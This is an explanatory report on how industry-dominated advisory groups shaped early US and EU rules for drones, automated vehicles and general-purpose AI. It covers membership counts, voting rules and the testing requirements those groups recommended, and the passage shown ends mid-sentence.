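# Industry-majority expert groups and the early rules for self-driving vehicles, drones and AI

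## What are these expert groups, and what power do they have?

An expert group is a group of people from outside government whom a public authority convenes to advise on a rule or draft one. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, told the European Ombudsman that its public register listed around 660 such groups and another 460 sub-groups. In the United States, the general term is advisory committee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation there, also has its own type, the aviation rulemaking committee, which it charters temporarily to recommend the content of a rule.

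When self-driving vehicles, drones and general-purpose AI models arrived, regulators in both places asked groups like these to help with the first rules. Many of the people the regulators picked were industry members, meaning representatives of a company or trade association that makes, sells or commercially uses the technology. Fewer represented outside parties, meaning people and groups that the technology affects but that neither make it nor profit from it, such as pedestrians, pilots of crewed aircraft and privacy groups. Much of the groups' discussion was about testing, specifically how much proof of safety a company must produce and who checks it.

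### One rule from charter to final text

The US rule on long-distance drone flight shows the whole sequence because its development has taken more than five years and produced documents at nearly every stage. The rule covers flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot watch the drone directly. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complained in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that for years companies could fly this way only under a patchwork of waivers and exemptions.

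In June 2021, the FAA chartered a committee on drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight (BVLOS) Operations Aviation Rulemaking Committee* page, the committee's task was to recommend "performance-based" requirements that would make these flights normal, safe, scalable and economically viable. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the manufacturer choose how to reach it. The FAA had therefore decided before the committee met that these flights should become routine and that the rule should not prescribe designs. The FAA intends the process to work this way. Under its handbook, *The Federal Aviation Administration Rulemaking and Federal Advisory Committees Manual* (2024), the sponsoring office settles the basic policy direction before the charter goes out, and a committee may not take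 up issues without the agency's direction.

The agency therefore controls most of the agenda, but it gives some of that control to an industry co-chair, who drafts the meeting agendas, runs the meetings, assigns tasks to working groups and decides whether anyone should take notes.

The committee delivered its *Final Report* in March 2022. NBAA (2025), the US association for business aviation, counts more than 70 recommendations in it. The FAA called a public meeting on the report. It also asked for comment on concepts it might use in future exemptions while it was still reviewing the recommendations, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation notice, *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations*. A committee's ideas can therefore reach operators through exemptions well before there is any rule.

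Congress then passed a law in 2024 that gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and 16 more to issue the final rule, but the agency missed the first deadline, in September 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In June 2025 the White House ordered a proposal within 30 days (FLYING, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). The FAA published one on 7 August 2025, which NBAA describes as based in part on the committee's report.

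A group's influence is most concrete when it proposes the wording of a rule. Under the FAA's manual, a committee may not submit its report as a finished rulemaking document unless its charter calls for one, but it may supply specific rule language if the sponsoring office requests it.

Thresholds, the numbers and categories that decide whom a duty binds, are easier to overlook, but changing one can bring a whole class of flights or pilots under a rule or exempt it. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the agency's 2025 proposal. Under that proposal, a drone would need equipment to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in two classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated category of ground. The FAA had also considered requiring crewed aircraft to carry a broadcasting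 device below 500 feet, but dropped the idea because of the cost.

The public had until 6 October 2025 to comment. The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed who should give way to whom. On 6 January 2026 it held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations, and later that month it reopened comments for 14 days on a short list of questions. In one, it asked whether a standard from RTCA, a private aviation standards body, could be used for a new kind of position-broadcasting device, and whether the agency should accept other industry standards. The choice of test method therefore came up late, as a technical detail, in a question that few people outside the industry could answer. The listening sessions also show that companies can reach a regulator without sitting on a committee.

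The FAA sent its final text to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, calls this one of the last stages before publication. Ryan reported that the text was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, and that its content was not public.

The FAA did not have to adopt any of the committee's recommendations at any point in this sequence. Under its manual, however, the agency should explicitly discuss the recommendations in the preamble to a proposal based on them. This helps anyone trying to trace the committee's influence, since both accepted and rejected advice should appear there.

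### Advising, drafting and writing the standard

Advice is formally the weakest power. An aviation rulemaking committee can only advise, and the Commission maintains that it remains fully independent in how it weighs its experts' advice. But advice can have a lot of influence if it comes early enough. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, in *European Commission reforms Expert Groups* (2016), pointed out that expert groups shape the first drafts of EU laws, and everyone who comes later has to argue against an existing text.

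Experts have more power when they draft the text themselves. The clearest example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it in a process with many interested parties, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed it as adequate. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the law by following it, so the experts' text has some of the effect of a regulation. But by the code's own terms, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and companies may prove compliance by other means. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and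 copyright.

The least visible power belongs to whoever writes the standard that a rule cites. A consensus standard is a technical specification agreed in a private standards body. A regulator can write a short, general rule ("the aircraft must be able to avoid a collision") and accept compliance with a consensus standard as proof that a product meets the rule. The standard's writers then decide what the test is and what counts as a pass. The BVLOS proposal relies on this method. According to FLYING, FAA-approved industry standards would replace traditional certification.

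A company can hold more than one of these powers. Its staff may sit on both the committee that recommends relying on industry standards and the body that writes those standards, so counting its seats on one committee can understate its influence.

### Four levels of testing requirement

A testing requirement is what a rule demands as proof of safety. It comes at one of four levels.

| Level | What the company must do | Who judges the result | Everyday example |
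|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing binding | Nothing, though it may test by choice | Nobody outside the company | A neighbour selling a used bicycle promises that the brakes work |
| Self-certification | Declare that the product meets the rule, and answer for a false declaration | The company, though the regulator may check later | A traveller takes the "nothing to declare" channel at customs |
| Independent testing | Submit the product to a tester with no stake in the outcome | The outside tester | A mortgage lender insists on a survey by someone who does not work for the seller |
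| Government approval | Wait for a public authority's consent | The authority | A learner must pass the state's driving test before driving alone |

In type certification, the traditional form of government approval for aircraft, the applicant shows that a design meets set criteria and the authority certifies it. A declaration of compliance is self-certification, in which the manufacturer states that its product meets the rule, as measured by a method the regulator has accepted. The third level is external evaluation, in which people independent of an AI model's developer test the model.

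The levels rank who does the judging, not how hard the test is. A company's own declaration against a demanding standard may protect people better than an official approval that depends on paperwork. The third level also guarantees little if the company chooses the tester, pays for the work and can keep the results to itself. One rule may use several levels, such as approval for heavy drones and a declaration for light ones. A fall of one level is therefore a reason to look at what replaced the old test, but it does not by itself prove that safety suffered.

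### Duties of balance and openness

US law on advisory committees dates back to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010) describes the concerns that led to it. Many citizens and members of Congress thought the committees duplicated one another and escaped proper oversight. Some thought the committees failed to represent the public interest, and closed meetings did not ease that suspicion.

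The remedy was partly procedural. For an FAA committee under the Act, the agency must announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, keep minutes and publish the papers. The committee must vote on its recommendations in public. These duties apply only to the full committee. Its subcommittees and working groups may meet in private, and a privacy group sued over this gap in the case of the FAA's Drone Advisory Committee.

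GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), the text kept by the agency that oversees these committees, also requires membership to be "fairly balanced", both in members' viewpoints and in relation to the committee's work. A companion clause guards against inappropriate influence from "any special interest".

In practice, this requirement has not been strict. The Act sets no quotas and does not list the viewpoints that must be represented. The National Academies note that the balance test plainly covers committees that Congress creates, but applies to those that agencies create only "to the extent" applicable, which the Act never defines. Courts have not filled the gap. In the 1980s, five consumer organisations and a group for older people challenged a federal committee on food safety because it had no consumer members. According to Judge Edwards's opinion in *Public Citizen v. National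 Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, the trial court dismissed the case because the groups had offered no specific evidence that the committee did not adequately represent their viewpoints. They also lost on appeal, with Edwards dissenting in part. Walters, in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, found that judges generally either decline to rule on balance or defer heavily to the agency, so the Act's main safeguard against domination by one interest goes mostly unused.

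The way agencies classify members can also cause problems. In 2004, government auditors at the GAO found that some agencies had appointed experts as "representatives" of their field. Representatives do not undergo the conflict-of-interest review required of experts who serve as special government employees.

Aviation rulemaking committees are exempt from the 1972 Act under the same statute that lets the FAA's Administrator set them up, as the FAA's *Advisory and Rulemaking Committees* page confirms. Under the manual, the FAA can choose the organisations it wants without advertising for members, meetings are closed unless the committee decides otherwise, and nobody has to keep minutes. It also lets the sponsoring office decide when the report becomes public. Outsiders can ask for records under freedom of information law.

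Some of the manual's smaller provisions probably burden outside parties more than companies. Members generally pay their own costs and must commit to long-term participation, which is easier with a corporate travel budget. They also may not show drafts to anyone, even to consult the people they represent. This rule hinders a delegate from a pilots' association, who speaks for a large and scattered membership, more than it hinders a manufacturer's head of regulatory affairs.

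The manual requires balance in viewpoints, interests and knowledge, but it also lists wanting a specific membership as a reason to choose this kind of committee. Its current edition is newer than the BVLOS committee. Someone who feels shut out cannot invoke the 1972 Act in court. Aviation committees can operate under that Act, however. In 2024 Congress created another drone body, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Charter of the Unmanned and Autonomous Flight Advisory Committee* places it under the Act.

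The European Ombudsman has observed that the European Commission's expert groups have no basis in the EU treaties. The Commission governs them by its own decision. The version in force, *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016), sorts expert group members into five types. Type A members are individuals who sit in a personal capacity and must act independently in the public interest. Type B members represent an interest that several organisations share. Type C members are organisations, including companies, charities, trade unions and universities. Types D and E are national authorities and other public bodies.

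Commission departments must normally recruit Type A, B and C members through a public call of at least four weeks, but they may skip the call in urgent cases or for "overriding priorities". They must aim for balanced membership "as far as possible", taking into account who applied. Departments publish agendas, minutes and members' submissions online, with exceptions that include commercial interests. These rules are considerably more open than the American exemption.

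Under the Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups, only type A members, who are appointed in a personal capacity, have to declare their interests. Company delegates are exempt because the interest they represent is already obvious. That is reasonable for one delegate, but the decision doesn't limit how many a group may have. If the members can't reach consensus, a simple majority decides, and those who lose the vote may attach their reasons to the report. A group in which companies hold most of the seats can therefore adopt a position over the objection of everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) complained that the reform left big business free to dominate the groups and so to steer policy. The European Ombudsman's inquiry, which accompanied the reform, made a more modest request that the public be able to learn whose viewpoints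 had influenced the Commission.

For general-purpose AI, the EU added another route through codes of practice, under Article 56 of the 2024 AI Act. The Commission's AI Office is in charge of getting them written. The Act's explanatory text, the European Commission's *Recital 116*, provides for the office to invite all providers of such models to participate and to consult civil society organisations "where appropriate". It aims for a code to reflect the state of the art and take account of diverse perspectives, which is looser than even the American balance test. The Commission and the AI Board then assess whether the code is adequate. The 2024 wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union.

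### Two accounts of what industry members do

Defenders and critics of industry-heavy groups agree on more than one might expect. The defence, which can be called the information argument, runs like this:

1. A good safety rule for a new technology depends on knowing how the technology fails and which tests would reveal the failures.
2. The companies that build it have most of this knowledge, and the regulator does not.
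3. Companies will share what they know, accurately enough, if they have a part in making the rule.
4. The regulator keeps the final decision and can discard advice that is merely self-serving.
5. So a rule made with industry members will contain better tests than one made without them.

Officials tend to justify these groups by the outside knowledge they bring. Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's First Vice-President, defended the 2016 reform by saying that rule-makers need outside expertise "to help us get it right" (*More transparent and balanced interest representation*, a press release reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles). The FAA's manual refers to first-hand information from the parties most affected.

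The capture argument takes its name from regulatory capture, the condition in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. It starts from the same dependence:

1. The regulator relies on companies for the facts.
2. Testing costs companies money and delays sales, while a good part of the harm from an unsafe product falls on other people.
3. A regulator that lacks the knowledge to write the rule also lacks the knowledge to notice what the companies left out.
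4. Outside parties, who have a reason to object, have too few seats, too little money or too little technical detail to put the record straight.
5. So companies can use the dependence to get weaker rules, without anyone having to lie or take a bribe.

If a regulator can check industry advice using its own engineers, accident data or a rival source of expertise, the fourth step of the information argument holds and the advice is mostly a gain. Without any of these, the regulator's final decision is a formality. Checking is hard when the rules are for a new technology, because there is little accident data yet and most of the people who understand the product work for the firms that make it.

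The two arguments lead to different predictions about testing requirements. If the information argument is right, industry-majority groups should sometimes ask for more testing, where a good test exists, and sometimes for less, where the old test measures the wrong thing. Their reasons should persuade engineers with no money at stake, and groups led by governments or independent scientists should reach roughly the same conclusions. If the capture argument is right, requirements should move mostly in one direction: from approval towards self-certification, from binding duties towards voluntary ones, or out of the rule and into a standard that the companies help to write. Disagreements should follow people's interests, with pilots, road users and privacy groups on the losing side, and groups without an industry majority should ask for more testing.

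A lower level of testing is not enough to decide between the two accounts. Type certification was developed for crewed aircraft, and both accounts can explain why a committee would want to replace it for a small delivery drone. It is more telling what the committee replaced it with, and whether anyone other than the manufacturer can check the drone.

A third possibility is that the composition of a group matters less than either side thinks, because agencies choose the members. A regulator that already wants a light rule, or has orders to produce one quickly, may fill the seats with companies. An earlier decision made outside the group would then explain both the industry majority and the light rule. The BVLOS charter set the direction before the committee first met, and Congress and the White House later set the pace. Individual cases can rarely rule this possibility out, though statistical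 studies of other advisory committees provide some evidence against it.

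## Which of the groups had an industry majority?

Industry had a majority on the 2017 US committee on automated transport and on the FAA's 2021 drone committee, though the drone committee result depends on which members count as industry. Industry had the most seats on the EU's first AI expert group, but fewer than half. Companies had no seats among the people who drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

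### The 2021 drone committee

The FAA released the committee's roster with its charter in June 2021, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. Of the committee's 87 member organisations, 17 worked in technology and networks, 6 were drone associations, 6 manufactured drones and 23 operated them. These four groups together made up 52 of the members, or 60%.

Some of the operators are delivery companies, while others, including a railway, a news channel and several electric utilities, use drones in the course of other work. They all belong in the count because they use the technology commercially and would save money under a permissive rule. Including test sites, a hobbyist group and a public safety group is harder to justify, since none of them is in business to make, sell or use drones. Excluding them leaves 47 industry members (54%).

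The count could arguably be 57 (66%), because the 52 leave out five trade bodies for aerospace, helicopters and oil. Including the oil bodies seems right, since oil companies use drones to inspect their pipelines. Including the three aerospace and helicopter bodies is more doubtful. They certainly represent industry, but many of their members build or fly the crewed aircraft that would have to share low airspace with drones, and all three voted against the committee's final report. Counting them as allies of the drone companies would exaggerate how united the industry side was.

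Developers and their associations alone come to 29 (33%). This is the most relevant figure if the worry is that companies will design the tests for their own products. It is probably too low, because some delivery companies, such as Wing and Zipline, design the drones they fly but are counted as operators.

The majority also depended on trade associations. The committee's final report, the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2022), lists 86 organisations as voting members, which differs slightly from the opening roster. Only about 36 of them (42%) were individual companies. Associations raised industry's share above half, and some of them represented firms that already had seats. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each had a seat, for example, and so did CTIA, the trade association for wireless companies.

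Privacy groups held 3 seats, or about 3%: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Somewhat more pilots' groups had seats, including the Air Line Pilots Association, AOPA and associations of Black, Latino and women aviators. Most of the other members were state and local governments, two tribal nations, universities, standards bodies, airports and an air traffic controllers' union. About 40 government observers also took part, according to an interview in Commercial UAV News' *This is long overdue*, but they had no vote.

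The committee's chairs fairly described its members as a diverse community of experts, but a diverse group can still have a majority that wants roughly the same thing.

### The 2017 automation committee and its successor

The US Department of Transportation set up its Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation in the last weeks of the Obama administration. It covered cars, trucks, trains, transit and drones. Government Technology's *New Committee to Advise U.S. DOT on Autonomous Vehicle Policy* lists 25 members, of whom 13 (52%) came from companies, including General Motors, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and Apple. Counting the heads of two trade associations, one for information technology and one for trucking, industry had 15 members (60%). Four of the companies (Amazon, FedEx, State Farm and Zipline) later had seats on the FAA's drone committee.

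Companies hold 13 of the 25 seats, so reclassifying a single member can remove their majority. State Farm, for example, is an insurer that pays out when cars crash, so it might well want stricter testing than a carmaker would. But the former airline captain Chesley Sullenberger is listed as the founder of a safety consultancy, which could also count as a company. The official minutes, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation Record of Meeting* (2017), name only 24 members. They omit Robert Reich, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, and without him the companies' share rises to 54%. Including the trade associations makes the majority much more secure, and there is little reason to leave them out, since their job is to represent companies.

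The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ACAT Charter* repeated the 1972 Act's "fairly balanced" requirement but also required the membership to reflect experience with future technology, business development and strategic planning. Such experience is common among technology executives but not among pedestrian advocates.

Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group, objected as soon as the department announced the names. In *Will Trump Let Robot Car Makers Guard The Robot Car Factories?*, its president, Jamie Court, complained that the committee did not have "a single consumer advocate" and asked the president-elect to dismiss the co-chair, Mary Barra of General Motors. The list has no one from a consumer group, but it does include a transport union leader, a specialist in disability policy, the head of the National Safety Council and two mayors, none of whom sold vehicles.

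A successor committee first met in January 2024. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, announced that one of its vehicle technology specialists would be among the 27 members. The announcement also mentions academia, think tanks, the public sector, labour and industry, but it does not give numbers for each, so it does not show whether industry had a majority.

### The EU's AI expert group

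In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy and investment. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) lists its final members as 23 experts from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. Industry therefore had 46% of the 50 seats, three short of a majority.

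EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 business members out of 56, also 46%. The larger total probably includes people who left early, since the Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list.

Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, defended the number of companies by saying that the group had to cover research, deployment, law and business, so it needed firms of different sizes from different sectors. This reasoning has some merit, but it also applies to civil society, which had six seats in total for groups as different as workers, consumers, patients and people who live under surveillance. EUobserver reported that, according to internal documents, the Commission had originally planned to include more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation, which represents unions across Europe, got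 in only after one of its member unions gave up a seat.

Whether industry lacked a majority depends on how the academics are counted. EUobserver found that at least nine academic and civil society members were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties, often worth millions of euros, to large technology companies. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi headed a laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft, and declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while serving on the group. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe.

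Both denied that the money affected their advice. Floridi said funders had no influence on the research, and Renda said Google had played no part in the appointment and had never interfered. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because academics who dislike the companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies fund. Those who take the posts may be sincere, but their views will still be overrepresented among the experts a government can choose from.

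Counting all nine as industry, which would give 35 of 56 (63%), goes too far. A grant to a large university is weak evidence about any one professor, and some of the nine may have had no contact with the money. The Technical University of Vienna was among the institutions with such ties, yet its professor on the group, Sabine Köszegi, told EUobserver that what Google does in practice is "not okay". Access Now, a digital rights organisation, also takes money from technology companies, but it pushed for regulation in the group.

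It is better to treat company-funded academics as a separate category and ask what each of them disclosed. Breton said that officials had checked the declarations of interest from members who sat in a personal capacity. But when EUobserver asked for the declarations, the Commission refused because it said they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these members declared a conflict.

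### The drafters of the EU code

The group that drafted the code for general-purpose AI fits the "industry-majority" label least well. It consisted of thirteen independent experts, none of whom represented a company. AI developers had the advantage of special access to the drafters but could only try to persuade them, whereas a company's delegate on the drone committee could help write a recommendation and then vote for it.

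Developers also had some leverage that seat counts don't measure. The code is voluntary, so if the drafters wanted it to have any effect, they had to write something developers would sign.

| Group | Members | Industry members | Other possible counts | Outside parties | Industry majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA drone committee, 2021 | 87 organisations | 52 (60%) | 29 (33%) developers and their associations; 47 (54%) without test sites, hobbyists and public safety; 57 (66%) with aerospace, helicopter and oil bodies | 3 privacy groups; several pilots' associations | Yes, unless only developers count |
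| US automation committee, 2017 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 13 (52%) companies only | Union, safety and disability members; no consumer group | Yes |
| Its successor, 2024 | 27 | No breakdown announced | None | At least one consumer organisation | Unknown |
| EU AI expert group, final form | 50 | 23 (46%) | 26 of 56 (46%) in EUobserver's count; more if company-funded academics count | 6 civil society members | No, but the largest bloc |
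| Drafters of the EU code | 13 | 0 | None | No seats for interest groups | No |

### Chairs, staff time and voting rules

Industry held a larger share of the drone committee's leadership posts than of its membership as a whole. An FAA official co-chaired the committee with representatives of Amazon and Xcel Energy, an electric utility. Air Methods, an air ambulance company, had replaced Xcel by the time of the final report. The committee had eight working groups across its two phases. Companies or trade groups led seven, and a drone test site led the other.

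One of the eight dealt with community interest, including safety "from the public's point of view". Its leader came from Zipline, a drone delivery company. All three privacy groups were in it during the first phase. In the second phase they joined three different working groups, led by AURA Network Systems, BNSF Railway and Wing, so each was the only privacy group in its working group. They may have split up on purpose to cover more of the work, since the FAA report says that members could choose their subgroups.

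The leadership of the other groups was more mixed. Barra shared the chair of the 2017 committee with Eric Garcetti, the mayor of Los Angeles, and under the committee's charter a federal official drew up the agenda after consulting the chair. This gave the government more control than it has over an aviation rulemaking committee, where the industry co-chair drafts the agenda. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the EU group, was a former Nokia executive, a background that a count based on members' current employers can miss.

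Staff time is probably the largest thing that seat counts leave out. In about nine months, the drone committee held 10 full meetings and circulated seven major drafts for comment. Williams put the effort at "tens of thousands of hours" in *A Truly Monumental Feat*, a post on the website of AURA, whose representative led one of the working groups. Companies that expect to make money from the rule can spare that time more easily than privacy groups.

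Differences in expertise widened the gap. In its letter of dissent, part of the FAA's *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022), EFF wrote that industry representatives had led the committee, set its agenda and "dominated in numbers". It praised the FAA's staff for being helpful and asking members to explain their terms. But the aviation members kept slipping back into jargon, and EFF's delegates could not always tell when a technical question had consequences for policy, so they may not have known when to use their vote.

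Lisa Ellman, who represented the Commercial Drone Alliance and led a working group, described the process in terms similar to EFF's. She was on the winning side, which is a reason not to discount EFF's account just because EFF lost. In the interview with Commercial UAV News, Ellman called the report "our industry's attempt to work with a very diverse group of stakeholders".

How much power a majority has depends on the voting rules. The FAA's current committee manual defines consensus as unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement, not majority rule. If a committee follows that definition, three determined members can hold up a recommendation. The drone committee's chairs accepted a lower standard. They acknowledged that the members were not unanimous but expressed confidence that a majority supported the recommendations, including the disputed ones on right of way and acceptable risk. Under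 that standard, the privacy groups could register their dissent but could not block a recommendation.

The Commission's fallback rule is a simple majority vote. If all 50 members of the AI group voted, the 23 from industry would need three votes from other members to win, while the six from civil society would need 20.

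## How did the first US drone committees affect testing?

The committees' clearest effect was on drones that fly over people. A 2016 committee advised the FAA to let manufacturers certify these drones themselves. The FAA agreed but set a test that was mostly harder to pass than the one the committee had in mind. The other groups of 2015 to 2017 had less direct effects. A registration task force chose a weight below which drones are exempt from many of the rules, a committee on remote identification failed to agree, and the standing Drone Advisory Committee did much of its work in private.

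### The 250-gram threshold

In late 2015 the FAA asked a task force which drones owners should have to register. Registration does not show that a drone is safe, since the owner only supplies details and marks the aircraft with a number. But the task force had to choose a weight below which drones would not have to be registered, and the FAA later reused that weight limit in safety rules.

The committee on flights over people explained the number in the report that accompanies the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2016). The task force used a graph relating the chance of death to impact energy, from a paper by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The task force chose 80 joules as the limit and, with several further assumptions, converted it into a weight of 250 grams (0.55 pounds). An object of that weight carries 80 joules at about 25 metres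 per second (57 miles per hour).

This method was rough because such estimates rested on studies of shrapnel and explosions, and a plastic quadcopter behaves differently from shrapnel. Researchers at ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA, told the committee that drones tend to tumble and deflect when they hit someone, transferring only 38% of their energy on average. The task force had probably been too cautious.

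### What the committee on flights over people proposed

In February 2015 the FAA suggested a class of "micro" drones that could fly over anyone, subject to some operating limits. These drones would weigh up to 4.4 pounds and be made of materials that break or bend on impact. After reading the public's comments, the agency left the idea out of its first general rule for small drones and turned to a committee instead. The rule, published in June 2016, prohibited flights over people who were not taking part unless the FAA granted the individual operator a waiver. The agency had issued only nine of these waivers, according to its later proposal, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2019).

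The FAA chartered the committee on 24 February 2016 and wanted a report by 1 April. The members met privately for six days in March. Companies and trade associations that make, sell or commercially use drones held 14 of the 27 seats (52%). Eleven of the 14 came from the drone, technology and toy businesses, including DJI, 3D Robotics, GoPro and Intel. The other three represented estate agents, news organisations and aerial photographers. Adding four members from crewed aviation businesses brings industry's share to 67%. Airline pilots and private pilots had seats, but privacy and consumer groups did not, and no member specifically represented the people drones would fly over.

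The committee spent its first three days on briefings, mostly by experts from government agencies, universities and the military. It relied largely on people who did not work for drone companies for information about how badly a falling drone hurts someone. This fits poorly with the information argument, which depends on companies having most of the relevant knowledge.

The committee assumed that any drone might fail and fall on someone. It did not estimate how often this would happen, only how severe the injury would be. For this it used the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and engineers developed for car crashes. The scale runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable), and level 3 is "serious", such as a fracture at the base of the skull with up to six hours of unconsciousness. The committee proposed four categories:

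- **Category 1:** drones of 250 grams or less, with no safety test.
- **Category 2:** heavier drones with at most a 1% chance of seriously injuring a person they hit. They would have to stay 20 feet above people's heads or 10 feet to the side.
- **Category 3:** drones with at most a 30% chance of seriously injuring a person they hit. They could not fly over crowds, and could fly over other people only at closed work sites or briefly in passing.
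- **Category 4:** drones with the same 30% limit, which could fly over crowds if the operator followed a written plan to reduce the risk.

The 30% figure applies only after a drone has failed and hit someone, so it is less alarming than it looks. The industry-majority committee asked for a test that was more demanding in one way than the FAA's 2015 idea, because manufacturers would have to measure the impact instead of just using breakable materials.

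### Who would certify the drones

The committee considered three ways to check a drone against these limits: certification by the FAA, certification by an independent laboratory, and self-certification by the manufacturer. It unanimously rejected the FAA option as impractical and too slow to keep up with the technology. It rejected mandatory laboratory testing as an unnecessary burden because the test would be a simple drop test. Every member supported self-certification for Categories 1 to 3, and the committee's report describes "consensus" for Category 4.

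The pilots' groups agreed, so it is hard to argue that industry simply outvoted everyone else. But a pilots' union has much stronger reasons to worry about collisions in the air than about who tests a drone that falls on a pavement. Pedestrians, who would have had the most to lose from a bad test, had no seat.

The argument against laboratories was also weaker than the unanimous vote suggests. If the test is simple, an independent laboratory should be able to run it cheaply. And by 2019 the test no longer looked simple. The FAA cited ASSURE research that found a vertical drop test measuring only energy was not the most accurate way to estimate injury. Manufacturers might instead use computer models of the aircraft and the human body, which are harder for an outsider to check.

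Most members wanted people who fly the lightest drones to take their knowledge test online, without a government background check. They argued that requiring a trip to a test centre would lead many people to ignore the rules altogether. The Air Line Pilots Association and the associations for helicopters, agricultural aviation and professional aerial photographers objected. They said that the committee had received no data to support this claim and that the subject was outside its charter. The photographers use drones commercially, so their association may have wanted new competitors to meet the same requirements as its members.

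*FAA Publishes Micro ARC Findings* (McNabb, 2016) reported that DJI welcomed the recommendations and that FAA head Michael Huerta said the committee would "serve as a model for future rulemaking advisory tasks".

### What the FAA accepted and refused

The FAA published its proposal in February 2019, almost three years after the committee reported. The agency accepted the committee's basic design, including the exemption for the lightest drones, the injury scale and the manufacturer's declaration, but changed most of the details.

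| Subject | Committee's advice, 2016 | FAA's proposal, 2019 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones of 250 grams or less | No safety test; manufacturer labels or declares the weight | No safety test; pilot checks the weight | Easier for manufacturers |
| Category 2 limit | 1% chance of serious injury, converted into energy per square centimetre | Injury no worse than from 11 foot-pounds delivered by a rigid object | Probably harder, especially for heavier drones |
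| Category 3 limit | 30% chance of serious injury, converted in the same way | Injury no worse than from 25 foot-pounds delivered by a rigid object | Hard to compare |
| Type of impact | Typical impact in the most probable failure | Most harmful impact in a typical failure | Harder |
| Propellers | Standard should focus on serious injury | No exposed parts that could cut skin | Harder |
| Distance from people | 20 feet above or 10 feet to the side | No minimum distance | Easier for operators |
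| Flights over crowds | Category 4 drones allowed, with a risk plan | No Category 4 | Harder for drones above the Category 2 limit |
| Pilots of the lightest drones | Online test, no background check | Existing certificate and background check stay | Harder than the committee wanted |

On the last point, the four dissenting associations got most of what they wanted. However, the FAA proposed training to replace the test that all drone pilots retook every two years.

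The FAA changed the unit of energy for a technical reason. Energy per square centimetre is a good measure of penetrating injuries, but a falling drone mostly causes blunt ones, and the area of contact depends on how the drone and the person are positioned. The agency took its two limits from safety standards for rocket launches and military test ranges. Under those standards, debris that delivers 11 foot-pounds has a low probability of seriously injuring someone, and debris that delivers 25 has a low probability of killing them.

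These are small amounts of energy. Ignoring air resistance, a one-pound object gains 11 foot-pounds by falling 11 feet, and a four-pound drone gains as much in less than three feet. If the drone transferred only 38% of its energy on impact, the ASSURE average, it could fall about seven feet before transferring 11 foot-pounds. The committee had heard that a quadcopter of four to five pounds might qualify for Category 2, depending on its design. Under the FAA's limit, a drone of that weight would need a parachute, a very soft body or some other way to soften the impact.

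In 2017 the EU's aviation safety agency proposed letting some drones fly over uninvolved people if they would transmit less than 80 joules to a person. That is looser than the FAA's limits, which are equivalent to about 15 and 34 joules.

The lightest drones have a significant exemption from the energy test. At the speed implied by the task force's calculation, a 250-gram drone carries about 59 foot-pounds of energy, more than twice the Category 3 limit. Much of that energy would not reach a person it hit, and the FAA agreed with the committee that the risk was low. But a slightly heavier drone needs a test even if it flies slower than a drone just under the weight threshold, which is exempt.

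The FAA was stricter about propellers because of research that came out after the committee finished. ASSURE found that all propellers can cut skin, and predicted that cuts from existing designs could be worse than the injuries from the impact. The committee's focus on serious injury would have allowed many such cuts, since even a disfiguring cut to the face may rank only as level 1 or 2.

This is fairly good evidence that industry advice does little harm when a regulator can check it. The FAA had its own researchers and established research on falling debris, and it used them to tighten the limits. That research was less helpful for deciding who should do the testing, and on that question the FAA followed the committee.

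### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The FAA's proposal set out a process with several steps:

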